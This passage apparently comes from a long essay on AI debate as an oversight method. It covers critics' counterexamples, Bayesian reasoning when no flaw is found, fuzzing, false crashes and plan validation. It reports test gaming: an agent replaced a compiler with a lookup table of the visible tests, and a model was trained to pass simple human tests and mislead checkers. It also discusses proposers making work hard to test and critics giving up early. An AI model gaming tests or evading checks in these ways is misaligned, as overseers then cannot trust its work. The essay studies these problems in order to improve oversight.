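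Opus 5 spent 9.7% of its turns running code, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found more bugs. But its median run also lasted 35 turns, compared with 17 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents weren't randomly assigned to run more or less code, so we can't tell whether Opus 5 found more bugs because it ran code more often or because it worked for longer.

The share of bugs that a reviewing agent described in its first five comments rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, released about five months later.

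Without the limit of five comments, Opus 5 found the bug in 75% of its runs. In the test-writing benchmark by Kusama and colleagues, the same model turned 79% of the written bug reports into a test that failed before the fix and passed after it. If the two steps were independent, a critic would find a bug and expose it with a test about 59% of the time. This is a rough guess, since the bugs that a reviewer notices may be easier to trigger than the rest, while a critic's suspicion is usually vaguer than a user's report.

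Adding more critics helps less than it would if they missed bugs independently. GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs alone. If five copies failed independently, at least one would find the bug 98.6% of the time. When Yang and colleagues combined five separate reviews into one, the share of bugs found rose only to 62.0%, at more than five times the cost. The combining step may have dropped some correct findings, but more likely, copies of the same model tend to miss the same bugs.

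### Why global flaws are harder to trigger

Bugs visible in the changed lines were easier to find than bugs that required looking at other files, knowing the project or running the code. After adjusting for the size of the change and other factors, the odds of finding a visible bug were 2.6 times as high. An agent that found half of the hidden bugs would find about 72% of comparable visible ones. On two large private codebases at one company, detection fell by as much as 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference accounted for about a fifth of the fall.

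Triggering is harder too, partly because it takes more setup. A critic can expose a division by zero by calling one function with an empty list, but exposing the double charge requires a customer, an order, a payment and a simulated bank that replies late. If each setup step has a 95% chance of being right, a three-step test works 86% of the time and a twenty-step test works 36% of the time.

Some global flaws also need several unusual conditions at once. Suppose the shop oversells only when two customers order the last kettle at the same moment while the nightly recount is running. If each of these three conditions holds independently in one random run out of 100, all three coincide in one run out of a million. Testing with random orders would be a poor way to find this flaw.

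The expected result can also be harder to state. Even on small programs, ATGEN's model often found an input that broke the program but could not give the right output. For the shop, the critic may have to work through several modules to calculate the right stock count.

But some global flaws are easy to trigger. The mix-up between kilometres and miles makes every journey come out about 61% too long, so any test with a known distance exposes it. And some local flaws are nearly impossible to trigger by chance. Certain contest programs compare texts by computing a hash of each with a fixed formula, so they wrongly treat two different texts as equal if the hashes match. With a billion possible hashes, a random pair matches about once in a billion tries. CodeHacker has a module that attacks this weakness. One of its methods generates many random texts and looks for any two whose hashes match.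 Since 40,000 texts contain about 800 million pairs, a match is more likely than not. The module applied to only about 0.4% of cases, but it broke the program in all of them.

A critic who understands the cause of a global flaw can take the same shortcut. If the stand-in for the bank always answers within a second, even a million random orders will never produce a double charge. But a critic who has read that the order module times out after five seconds can set the stand-in's delay to six and see a double charge on the first run.

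## What should a judge conclude when no counterexample is produced?

A critic that looks for a counterexample will often find none, and the judge still has to rule. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra warned against reading much into a failed search, writing in *On the reliability of programs* that people can use testing "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". Since nobody can try every input, even for something as simple as a multiplication instruction, he argued that programmers must prove their programs correct.

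A judge can rarely get proof that an artifact has no flaws and usually has to decide how likely it is to be flawed. A failed search for a counterexample lowers that probability, and a more thorough search lowers it more. Not finding lost keys after searching a small flat for an hour is good evidence that they are somewhere else, but not finding them after a glance into one drawer is almost no evidence.

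### Updating on silence

Let p be the probability, before the debate, that the artifact is flawed. Let d be the probability that the critic produces a valid counterexample if it is. Assume for simplicity that the critic never wins against sound work. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a flaw after the critic has found nothing is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Take 100 artifacts, 30 of them flawed, and a critic that exposes 70% of flawed work. It exposes 21 and stays silent on the other nine, as well as on the 70 sound ones. So 9 of the 79 artifacts that survive, or about 11%, are flawed. Other values give:

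| Chance of a flaw before the debate | After silence, d = 0.1 | After silence, d = 0.7 | After silence, d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 28% | 11% | 2% |
| 70% | 68% | 41% | 10% |

When a weak critic produces no counterexample, the judge has little more reason to believe the work is correct. The judge's conclusion should also depend on how often such work is defective. About two thirds of the GPT-5.4 patches that Guo and colleagues collected were defective. At that rate, even when a fairly good critic produces no counterexample, the probability that a patch is correct is still close to 50%.

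Search teams use the same calculation to look for sunken ships. Wrecks are harder to spot in deep water, so after an unsuccessful search the wreck is less likely to be in the shallows and more likely to be in deep water. Something similar happens with flaws. Suppose 20 of the 30 flawed artifacts have a local flaw, which the critic finds 90% of the time, and 10 have a global flaw, which it finds 30% of the time. The critic again exposes 21 and misses 9, but 7 of those 9 have global flaws. For an artifact that survives, the chance of a local flaw drops from 20% to under 3%, while the chance of a global flaw drops only from 10% to 9%.

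### Measuring the critic on planted flaws

The judge can estimate d by planting known flaws in sound artifacts and measuring the fraction the critic exposes. The estimate is imprecise unless the judge plants a fairly large number of flaws. If the critic exposes 14 out of 20, the best estimate of d is 0.7, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.88. Suppose an artifact has a 30% chance of a flaw before the debate. If the critic then produces no counterexample, the remaining chance of a flaw could be anywhere from about 5% to 19%.

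The bigger problem is that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Someone who plants a flaw usually makes one change to working code, whereas real flaws often come from a misread requirement or a situation nobody considered. The planter also tends to keep only flaws that some test can trigger, as Qi and colleagues did with their Java bugs. A critic trained on many planted flaws may also learn the planter's habits.

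There is little direct evidence on the size of this difference. The closest comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier research, a probe had almost perfectly separated flawed programs from sound ones on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe, with more tuning, on a model whose errors had come from ordinary training, and it did hardly better than guessing. A probe doesn't run anything, so this doesn't tell us how much a critic's d would fall. But if d were 0.7 on planted flaws and 0.35 on real ones, a judge in the 30% case who assumed 0.7 would put the chance of a real flaw at 11% instead of the correct 22%.

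Reintroducing real bugs from a project's past by undoing their fixes avoids the problem. But if a fix is public, it may have been in the critic's training data, which would make d look too high. An organisation can also track how much accepted work later turns out to be flawed, though this misses flaws that are never discovered.

### Random runs and the rule of three

A machine can search for counterexamples without a clever critic by drawing inputs at random, as a fuzzing tool does, and running the artifact on each. If the artifact fails on a share f of such inputs, all of n runs pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 3,000 runs without a failure bound the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the rate were any higher, at least 95% of such test campaigns would have hit a failure.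 The same bound at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 runs. If a run fails and the proposer repairs the fault, the count starts again at zero.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. A shop that takes a million orders a year could satisfy this bound and get 1,000 of them wrong.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way. If all 3,000 orders went over a good connection, the judge learns nothing from them about lost replies. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of a flaw in an Android app that appears only when the battery runs low. A fuzzer that cannot produce a low-battery signal will never find it. The judge also cannot apply the rule to 30 suspicious inputs that a critic picked by hand, because they are not a random sample. Such inputs may still be better evidence than a random sample, as the six-second bank delay was.

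A judge can also use prior knowledge of the software. In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) derived formulas that combine random test results with information about the inputs and prior assumptions about the failure rate. For example, if every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, 3,000 passing random tests leave an expected failure rate of about 1 in 3,000.

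Researchers disagree about how much a fuzzing campaign shows when it finds no bugs. *STADS* (2018) treats new program behaviours like undiscovered species and estimates the probability U that the next input will reveal one. In one campaign, U fell to about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. The paper takes 1 − U as the likelihood that bugs are absent, and offers this as a partial answer to Dijkstra's claim that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that fuzzing provides little or no empirical evidence about what remains undiscovered.

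The two papers partly address different questions. U is the chance that this fuzzer's next input reveals a new behaviour, and at a thousand inputs a second, even a chance of 2 in 100 million means a new behaviour roughly every 14 hours. Attackers don't choose inputs at random, so a very low failure rate on random inputs is weak evidence for a security claim. A further problem for oversight debates is that most fuzzers detect only crashes and similar errors, and the shop's kettle count came out wrong without anything crashing.

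### Why the proposer's passing tests are weaker evidence

If the critic produces no counterexample, the proposer may submit tests that pass. Even if a clean rerun confirms them all, these are much weaker evidence than one failing test from the critic. Even if the critic tried a million inputs and reported only one, the artifact still fails on that input.

The same kind of selection invalidates the proposer's evidence. Suppose the proposer runs 10,000 random orders, sees ten failures, and submits 3,000 of the passes. Those passes would appear to satisfy the rule of three, but the rule applies only if the neutral machine draws the inputs itself, after the proposer has committed to a version of the code, and reports every run. An honest proposer can also select favorable cases unintentionally, because it tests the cases it thought of while writing the code, and the code probably handles those.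 This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a pass on a generated test barely changed the odds that a patch was acceptable.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing tests can mislead when the programmer has seen them. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, each with a specification and a set of visible tests. Each visible test checks one feature, while hidden tests check the same features in combination and add no requirements beyond the specification. The study did not include a debate or a judge.

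The agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests and much lower on many of the hidden ones. One agent that had to write a C compiler instead built a 2,900-line lookup table of the visible test programs and their correct outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the program managing the search kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

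Cheating this blatant was rare. More often the agents built each feature separately and the features failed when combined, which makes these failures global flaws. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could combine two tables and group rows, but it could not group rows by a column that came from combining tables. The gap between visible and hidden scores also tended to widen with program size. Its 90th percentile rose about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the gap on the database from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler the gap grew by 25 points.

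Stronger models had smaller gaps, and newer models have overtaken the ones used in this experiment, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. But no model closed the gap, and Zhao and colleagues warn that even a gap of zero would not prove a program correct, because the hidden tests are finite too.

The mere fact that a proposer wrote tests is even weaker evidence. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on the same 500 software issues. GPT-5.2 created new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 85% of the issues it solved and 80% of those it didn't, so a judge who knew only that it had written some would learn almost nothing about whether it had solved the issue. When Chen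 and colleagues told four models to write more or fewer test files, the number of solved issues changed by at most 13 out of 500. The files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one, which suggests that the models wrote them largely to see what the code was doing.

Tests that the judge writes are safer, but a proposer can learn to get past those too. Wen and colleagues trained a small model to write programs that passed the two simplest tests of each problem, because people who check programs tend to write simple tests. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. Training had barely improved the programs, but the share of wrong programs that the students approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, so their d fell from about 0.70 to 0.52. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a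 student wrote, while some from the trained model passed all three to five of a student's tests, which the model had never seen. Anyone who uses debate verdicts to train a proposer should therefore keep measuring the critic's d during training.

Passing tests can rule out a counterexample when there are few enough inputs to try them all. They can also complete a proof, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. Suppose a shop charges a different delivery fee for each of three weight bands. If the proposer can show that the code treats all weights within a band alike, one test per band is enough. The critic can then attack the specific claim that the code treats those weights alike.

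### A critic with a reason to stop

So far d has been a fixed property of the critic, but it also depends on how hard the critic tries. Suppose a critic earns 100 points if it finds a valid counterexample and nothing otherwise, and loses 5 points for each hour of searching. If the artifact is flawed, each hour has a 20% chance of exposing the flaw. When 30% of artifacts are flawed, the expected reward for the first hour is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 points, so the critic searches. If it finds nothing, a flaw is less likely, and the expected reward for the second hour falls to 5.1 points. For a third hour it would be 4.3, so the critic stops after two unsuccessful hours, when there is still a 22% chance that the artifact is flawed.

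If only 10% of artifacts are flawed, even the first hour of searching is worth only 2 points, so the critic never starts. The judge then learns nothing from its silence. A proposer with a good record would therefore get the least scrutiny.

The judge can't distinguish a critic that gave up, a critic too weak to find the flaw and an honest critic facing a sound artifact, because none of them submits a counterexample. The judge could ask for a log of every run the critic tried, and the neutral machine could repeat a few of them. That would expose a critic that did nothing, but a critic could still fill the log with pointless runs to appear thorough.

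### Several critics, planted flaws and "undecided"

When a critic produces no counterexample, the odds of a flaw are multiplied by 1 − d, where d is the chance that the critic would produce one if a flaw existed. Five critics that miss flaws independently would multiply the odds by (1 − d)⁵, but real critics are not independent. If d is 57.3% for one critic and 62.0% for five copies of it, as in Yang and colleagues' reviews, one silent critic lowers a 30% chance of a flaw to 15.5%, and five lower it to 14.0%. Five independent critics would lower it to 0.6%. The comparison is loose because those reviewers only had to describe the bug, not demonstrate it with an executable counterexample.

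*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* gives two reasons why estimating the number of remaining flaws from the overlap between two searches fails for fuzzing, although ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches. It is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same fault, and the two searches are not independent. If a judge applied the method to two critics that share a blind spot, they would find the same flaws and the estimate would be too low. Critics built on different models, or using different methods such as fuzzing and careful reading, should overlap less. They also need separate rewards, because five critics that split one prize have less reason to search than one critic that keeps it.

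Rewarding critics for finding planted flaws addresses the incentive problem more directly. If the organisers secretly plant a flaw in a random 20% of artifacts, an artifact from the proposer with the good record has a 28% chance of containing a flaw, planted or original. The first hour of search is then worth 5.6 points instead of 2, which gives the critic a reason to look, and the organisers can also measure d. The planted flaws must be indistinguishable from real ones, or the critic will search for those and ignore the rest. The organisers must also judge the proposer on the original version.

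Some debates will leave too much doubt to accept or reject the artifact, so the judge should be able to answer "undecided" and send it for more searching or to a specialist. When to do this depends on the costs. Suppose accepting a flawed payment module costs 100, rejecting a sound one costs 10, and a specialist who is always right costs 3. The judge should accept if the chance of a flaw is below 3%, reject if it is above 70%, and otherwise call the specialist. If that chance starts at 30% and a critic that finds 95% of flaws (d = 0.95) reports none, it falls to about 2% and the judge should accept. With d = 0.7 it falls only to about 11%, so the judge should call the specialist.

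When verdicts are used as rewards, a proposer with flawed work gains by making it hard to test if "undecided" earns a higher reward than rejection. One way to do this is the kind of convoluted rewriting that lowered GPT-5.4's success in Qi and colleagues' benchmark. Giving both verdicts the same reward would remove that incentive, but it would also penalize sound work whenever the critic was too weak to clear it. The specialist's eventual answer is a better basis for the reward when the developer can wait for it.

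## How can a failing run mislead the judge?

A judge who sees a test fail has good reason to reject the work, but correct work can also fail a faulty test. Rerunning the test on a clean, neutral machine protects the judge from a critic that misreports its own run, but from little else, because a test that expects the wrong result will fail there too. A counterexample can be invalid in several ways, and some are much easier than others for a proposer to show to a judge who cannot read code.

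### The test expects the wrong result

Early in their debate experiments, Elasky and Nakasako found that 171 of the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous specifications. They report that debates often exposed such faults where consultancies did not, because disagreements between two models over a solution often revealed a real ambiguity in the task. Repairing the benchmark raised judges' measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points, which suggests that many of the apparent judging errors came from bad questions and labels.

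Experts who read the tests miss many of these faults. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues in Python projects, and kept 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 if the other 362 are all sound.

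In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One issue was a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, to show the types that programmers write beside their variables. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails with an import error.

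In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. In one such problem, a SymPy function that solves equations in modular arithmetic missed the root x = 0 of x⁵ = 289 mod 17 (289 is 17 × 17, so it leaves remainder 0). The tests came from a change that fixed this and two other issues, so models that fixed only what the description asked for often failed.

A proposer could show either fault to a judge who knows no Python. For the first, the neutral machine searches the claim for the word `get_annotation` and finds nothing. For the second, the critic has to point to a sentence in the claim that requires the extra behaviour, and no such sentence exists. In both cases the judge reads only the claim, which it had to read anyway.

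An ambiguous requirement is only a little harder to deal with. Suppose the shop promises delivery "within two days" and the critic's test fails when an order placed on Friday arrives on Monday. The proposer can show in one line that the promise might mean working days, but the judge then has to ask the client or choose an interpretation.

Running a test is meant to spare the judge some reading, but the judge has to do that reading after all when the expected value comes from a long calculation. If the critic's test expects a payroll total of 48,212.60 and the proposer says 48,190.10 is right, neither number appears in the specification. So the debaters would have to set out both calculations and find the first line where they differ, and the judge would have to rule on that line.

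After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software agents then examined those 286, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers per task, working separately, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%, which includes tasks whose tests are too lax and let incomplete fixes pass, so it isn't the share whose tests reject good work. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

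Engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks five times, for a total of 1,430 reviews. They also had the correct solutions to compare with, which no judge in an oversight debate will have.

A debate can also make the problem worse, because the critic chooses which test to submit. Suppose the artifact is sound and 4% of the critic's tests have a wrong expectation. If the critic writes one test, it will probably pass. If it writes 50, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. Every failing test on sound work is faulty, so searching harder for a failure only makes the critic more likely to find one of its own mistakes.

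Many failures can come from one faulty check, so they may be no stronger as evidence than a single failure. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fuzzing run on a parser for YAML, a text format for settings files. The researchers added a check that a certain relation held between two results, and the fuzzer reported 141 crashes, all from failures of that check. The relation does not hold for one kind of YAML text, so the crashes did not reveal a bug in the parser. The researchers explained the mistake to ChatGPT, gave it a crashing input and asked for a better check. Three more hours of fuzzing produced 162 crashes, again all from the check, and a clean rerun would have reproduced every one.

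The proposer has a good answer here. The critic's rule is a claim about all inputs, so one counterexample refutes it. The neutral machine can run the same check on a trusted second parser. If that parser also breaks the rule on the same text, the rule is probably wrong, and the judge doesn't need to know YAML to see this.

### The harness misuses the code

A fuzzing tool produces random bytes, but a library's functions expect pictures, dates or open files. A harness is the small program that converts the bytes into these inputs, and it can easily call the library in a way that no real program would.

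*FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LibRaw, a library that reads camera files. One of its internal functions expects a complete image object and doesn't check that it got one. The harness gave it random bytes of random length, and when there were too few bytes, the function read past the end and crashed. If every caller inside the library passes a complete image object, no user will see this crash.

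*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from libaom, a video library, where the fault is harder to see. The harness lets the fuzzer choose between two picture formats, one of which stores a quarter as many colour values as the other, but it always reserves memory for the smaller format. When the fuzzer picks the larger format for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each colour layer needs 10,000 bytes but gets 2,500, so the encoder reads past the end.

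The crash happens five calls below the library's public function and looks exactly like a bug in the encoder. An earlier tool, PromeFuzz, had a language model review the crash together with a summary of the documented rules for that function. The summary was accurate, but it left out the rule the harness broke, which appeared elsewhere, in the description of the picture formats.

In much of the published work, false crashes outnumber real ones. Lyu and colleagues ran four systems on 20 C and C++ libraries and checked by hand the crashes that each system reported as library bugs. Amusuo and colleagues counted the crashes from OSS-Fuzz-Gen, Google's system for writing harnesses. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) gives figures for the HarnessAgent system. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) give figures for their own system, QuartetFuzz, in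 *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*.

| System | Crashes or reports counted | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 315 | 99.7% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 435 | 99.1% |
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 84 | 94.4% |
| HarnessAgent | 58 | 43 | 74% |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 4,835 | about 3,400 | 70% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 26 | 20.3% |
| QuartetFuzz | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |

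The rows count different things. The QuartetFuzz row covers only bug reports that the researchers sent to a project's maintainers, who had confirmed 29 and not yet ruled on 11. Lyu and colleagues built FuzzAgent, so their comparison of it with its rivals isn't independent. None of these systems faced an opponent, but a critic that writes a harness and submits every crash could still be wrong most of the time.

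Most of PromeFuzz's errors came from missing evidence. In 239 of its 315 false crashes, the mistake was visible only in the contents of the objects while the program ran, as with the undersized colour layers. In another 55, the tool had not looked up the relevant rule. In only 21 cases, the model had the evidence it needed and misread it. FuzzAgent therefore inspects the objects at the moment of the crash and uses what it finds to look up the right rule.

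QuartetFuzz checks the harness before fuzzing starts. The harness must have no bugs of its own, call the library in a valid order with valid arguments, use public functions, and target code worth attacking. QuartetFuzz also writes inputs meant to break the harness. These checks stopped 58 false crashes, 14 of them in harnesses that open-source projects were already using.

In a debate, the proposer can do much of this checking. In the colour-layer example, it can correct the size and ask for a rerun. If the crash disappears, the judge has good evidence that the harness caused it, without having to read the harness. The critic can still respond with a correctly sized picture that crashes the encoder. In the camera-library example, the proposer can ask for a crash that starts from an actual camera file. Amusuo and colleagues automated a similar check by asking a model whether a library's real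 callers could cause each crash. This cut the number of reported crashes by 57% to 61%, though some of the discarded crashes may have been real.

The judge should not require every bug to be reproducible through the program's ordinary interface. Of the 21 bugs that Lyu and colleagues found in libaom, seven could be triggered through the library's own command-line tools, which rules out the harness as the cause of those seven. A rule that accepted only such cases would have discarded the other 14.

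A failing run is hardest to judge when it depends on an unwritten rule. FuzzAgent reported that libvpx, another video library, ran out of memory on a certain input. The maintainers closed the report because the format allows pictures of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels, and they expect a picture that large to need a huge amount of memory. The documentation doesn't contain this rule, so the proposer could not have quoted it, and a judge would have had to ask the maintainers.

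A critic may also miss a real flaw because its own harness is faulty. Sheng and colleagues examined 586 harnesses in use at 70 projects and found 53 faults, 45 of which maintainers confirmed. Repairing the harnesses exposed two bugs they had hidden, one of which had been in the OpenSSL encryption library for over 25 years.

### The machine, the moment or an older fault

Flaky tests can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found 810 flaky tests in 10,000 test-suite runs from 24 Java projects.

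Repeated failures are strong evidence against flakiness if the runs are independent. A flaky test that fails by chance one time in 20 would then fail five times in a row only about three times in ten million. But flaky failures are often not independent. In *Systemic Flakiness*, 75% of the flaky tests belonged to groups that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each, which suggests shared causes. If the cause is a network service that is down for an hour, five reruns within that hour will all fail.

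The neutral machine should therefore spread its reruns over time and run a few unrelated tests alongside them. If those tests fail too, the cause is probably the machine or the network. The proposer only has to request these runs, and the judge sees a list of passes and failures.

A test that the proposer calls flaky may also be failing because of a real bug in the proposer's work. The shop that oversells its last kettle when two orders arrive at the same moment will fail only occasionally. A fault that occurs in one run out of 20 has only a 23% chance of appearing at least once in five reruns, so requiring every rerun to fail would exclude nearly all such faults. The machine can instead replay a recorded failing run with the same order of events. If the replay fails every time, the judge only has to decide whether real customers could cause that order of events.

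A project's history can help show which of its older tests are flaky. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) counted 62 flaky tests over 23 releases of Qiskit Terra, the core of a toolkit for quantum computing, and 52 of them were flaky in more than one release. A proposer could point to a list of such tests, but it wouldn't cover a test the critic had just written, which has no history.

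A difference in the environment can make correct code fail a test every time. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version. The proposer can easily rebut such a failure, since it specified the environment before the debate began and the judge only has to compare two version numbers.

A failure can also be real and repeatable but older than the work under review. Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, studied 77,354 failed builds in seven Java projects. Each build compiles the code and runs its tests after a change. In a random sample of 383 failed builds, developers had written that 45 were unrelated to the change in question. The median time between the failure notice and such a comment ranged from 2.4 hours in one project to 8.4 hours in another, though developers presumably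 weren't working on the failure for much of that time.

Running the same test on the version before the change settles most of these cases in minutes. If the test fails there too, the change didn't cause the failure. This defence works only if the proposer's claim was only about the change. If the proposer claimed that the whole codebase was correct, an old fault refutes the claim just as a new one would.

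### Failures that are real but minor

One valid counterexample refutes a claim about every input, and almost every such claim about a large codebase is false for some input. A capable critic would therefore win nearly every debate about one, so the judge's verdicts would no longer separate good work from bad.

Claims that allow for some failures avoid this, but they need a different kind of evidence. If the proposer claims that at most one order in 1,000 goes wrong, a single bad order doesn't refute the claim. The neutral machine, not the critic, has to pick the orders, and it has to draw them at random. In a sample of 3,000 orders, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce three failures on average, and eight or more only about 1% of the time, so eight failures would be strong evidence against the claim. A rare failure that does great harm needs a separate claim.

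Minor failures also use up the judge's time. The code-review formula of Trębacz and colleagues weighs a finding's expected saving against the costs of checking it and of false alarms. Suppose a correct finding saves 60 minutes, checking takes 10 and a false alarm costs 20:

- right 90% of the time: 0.9 × 60 − 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 42 minutes
- right 30% of the time: 0.3 × 60 − 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −6 minutes
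- right 30% of the time, with a runnable test that cuts checking to 2 minutes: 0.3 × 60 − 2 − 0.7 × 20 = 2 minutes

With these figures, a finding must be right 37.5% of the time to break even, or 27.5% if it comes with the runnable test. Even if checking took no time, the threshold would be 25%, because each false alarm would still waste 20 minutes. With the two-minute check, a crash from PromptFuzz, which is right less than 6% of the time, would lose about 17 minutes on average, while one from FuzzAgent would gain about 42.

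A true finding can also waste time. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a typo in a personal research notebook may not be worth reporting. If a critic submits 200 genuine failures that each save the client half a minute but take two minutes to check, the client loses five hours overall. The judge may also take 200 failures as a sign that the work is terrible.

Grouping the failures by cause leaves the judge far fewer to consider. Lyu and colleagues grouped crash reports this way and, together with other filters, reduced 1,098 reports to 128. In a debate, the proposer can group failures by offering a repair. If one small repair makes 40 failing tests pass, the judge can count them as one flaw without reading them. The critic may reply with a new test of the same kind, in case the repair only special-cases the 40 inputs.

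The judge can also limit the critic to a few submissions, ranked by importance, and penalize it for unsuccessful ones. When Sheng and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of 50 open-source projects about harnesses and bug reports made with AI, 58% never replied. The others worried mainly about the volume of false reports that earlier tools had sent them, which is some evidence of what happens without limits.

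A run can't show whether a failure matters. The maintainers who reviewed FuzzAgent's findings put off two of them as out of scope for the current release, although the program did fail on those inputs. For the kettle count, the judge would want to know how often replies get lost, how many customers order something that isn't there, and what an apology costs, and would have to go back to reading to find out, this time about the business instead of the code.

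The client can do most of this before the debate by weighting each claim by how much its failure would matter, for instance 100 for "no customer pays twice" and 1 for "the columns in the sales report line up". A confirmed failure then gets the weight of the claim it refutes. The judge has to set the weight of any failure that nobody foresaw.

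## What can simulators and model checkers show about plans and designs?

In most of the examples so far, the neutral machine could run the artifact itself. Nobody can run a plan before carrying it out, or a design before building it, so the machine runs a model instead, a simplified description of the world that the plan will meet. If the plan fails in the model, the proposer can dispute the run's output, and a clean rerun settles that. The proposer can also object that the model is wrong, which a rerun can't settle because it uses the same model.

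The proposer raised the same objection in the kettle example, saying that the test's unreliable connection behaved differently from the real one. In that test, though, only the connection was a stand-in, and the code around it was real. In a simulation of a hospital evacuation plan, the staircases, the patients and the fire are all stand-ins.

The tools that produce such runs need different amounts of information about the world. A plan validator needs the rules for each action in the plan. A model checker needs a description of everything that could happen next in every situation. A simulator usually also needs data on how long things take and how often they go wrong.

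### Checking a plan one step at a time

Suppose a van leaves a depot with vaccines for three clinics. Each of the three legs takes 2.5 hours, and the van stops for 45 minutes at each of the first two clinics, so it reaches the third after 9 hours. The cold box keeps the vaccines usable for 8 hours.

A plan validator takes a description of the possible actions, the starting situation, the goal and the plan. For each action, the description lists the preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and the effects, which change the situation afterwards. The validator works through the plan in order and reports the first step whose preconditions don't hold. VAL, a widely used validator, does this for plans written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. For the van, the check would go like this:

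| Step | Hours since loading | Precondition | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to clinic 1 | 0 to 2.5 | Vaccines on board | Yes |
| Deliver at clinic 1 | 2.5 to 3.25 | Vaccines loaded at most 8 hours ago | Yes |
| Drive to clinic 2 | 3.25 to 5.75 | Vaccines on board | Yes |
| Deliver at clinic 2 | 5.75 to 6.5 | Vaccines loaded at most 8 hours ago | Yes |
| Drive to clinic 3 | 6.5 to 9 | Vaccines on board | Yes |
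| Deliver at clinic 3 | From 9 | Vaccines loaded at most 8 hours ago | No |

This is a global flaw, since no single leg or stop is too long. It is also easy to judge, because the proposer can only dispute the input numbers, and the judge can check the 8-hour figure in the cold box's manual.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes making up for language models' weakness at planning by having external programs or people check the plans the models suggest. The paper calls these checkers critics, but they are not debaters, and there is no judge. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applies the idea to travel planning. A program first converts the plan from prose into a structured data format. The checkers then examine it and report any problems to the language model, which tries again. The loop ends when every checker approves or after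 ten rounds.

A plan that passes is correct only relative to the description of the actions, which a language model may help to write in the LLM-Modulo framework. If the description leaves out fuel, the validator will approve a route that strands the van halfway to the third clinic. In a debate, the critic would do better to look for missing preconditions than to recheck the steps. If it finds one, such as a limit of 6 hours of driving per tank, it can add it to the description and ask for a rerun.

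### Exploring every state of a small model

A validator follows one fixed sequence of steps, but in many designs several machines or people act at once, in an order that nobody controls.

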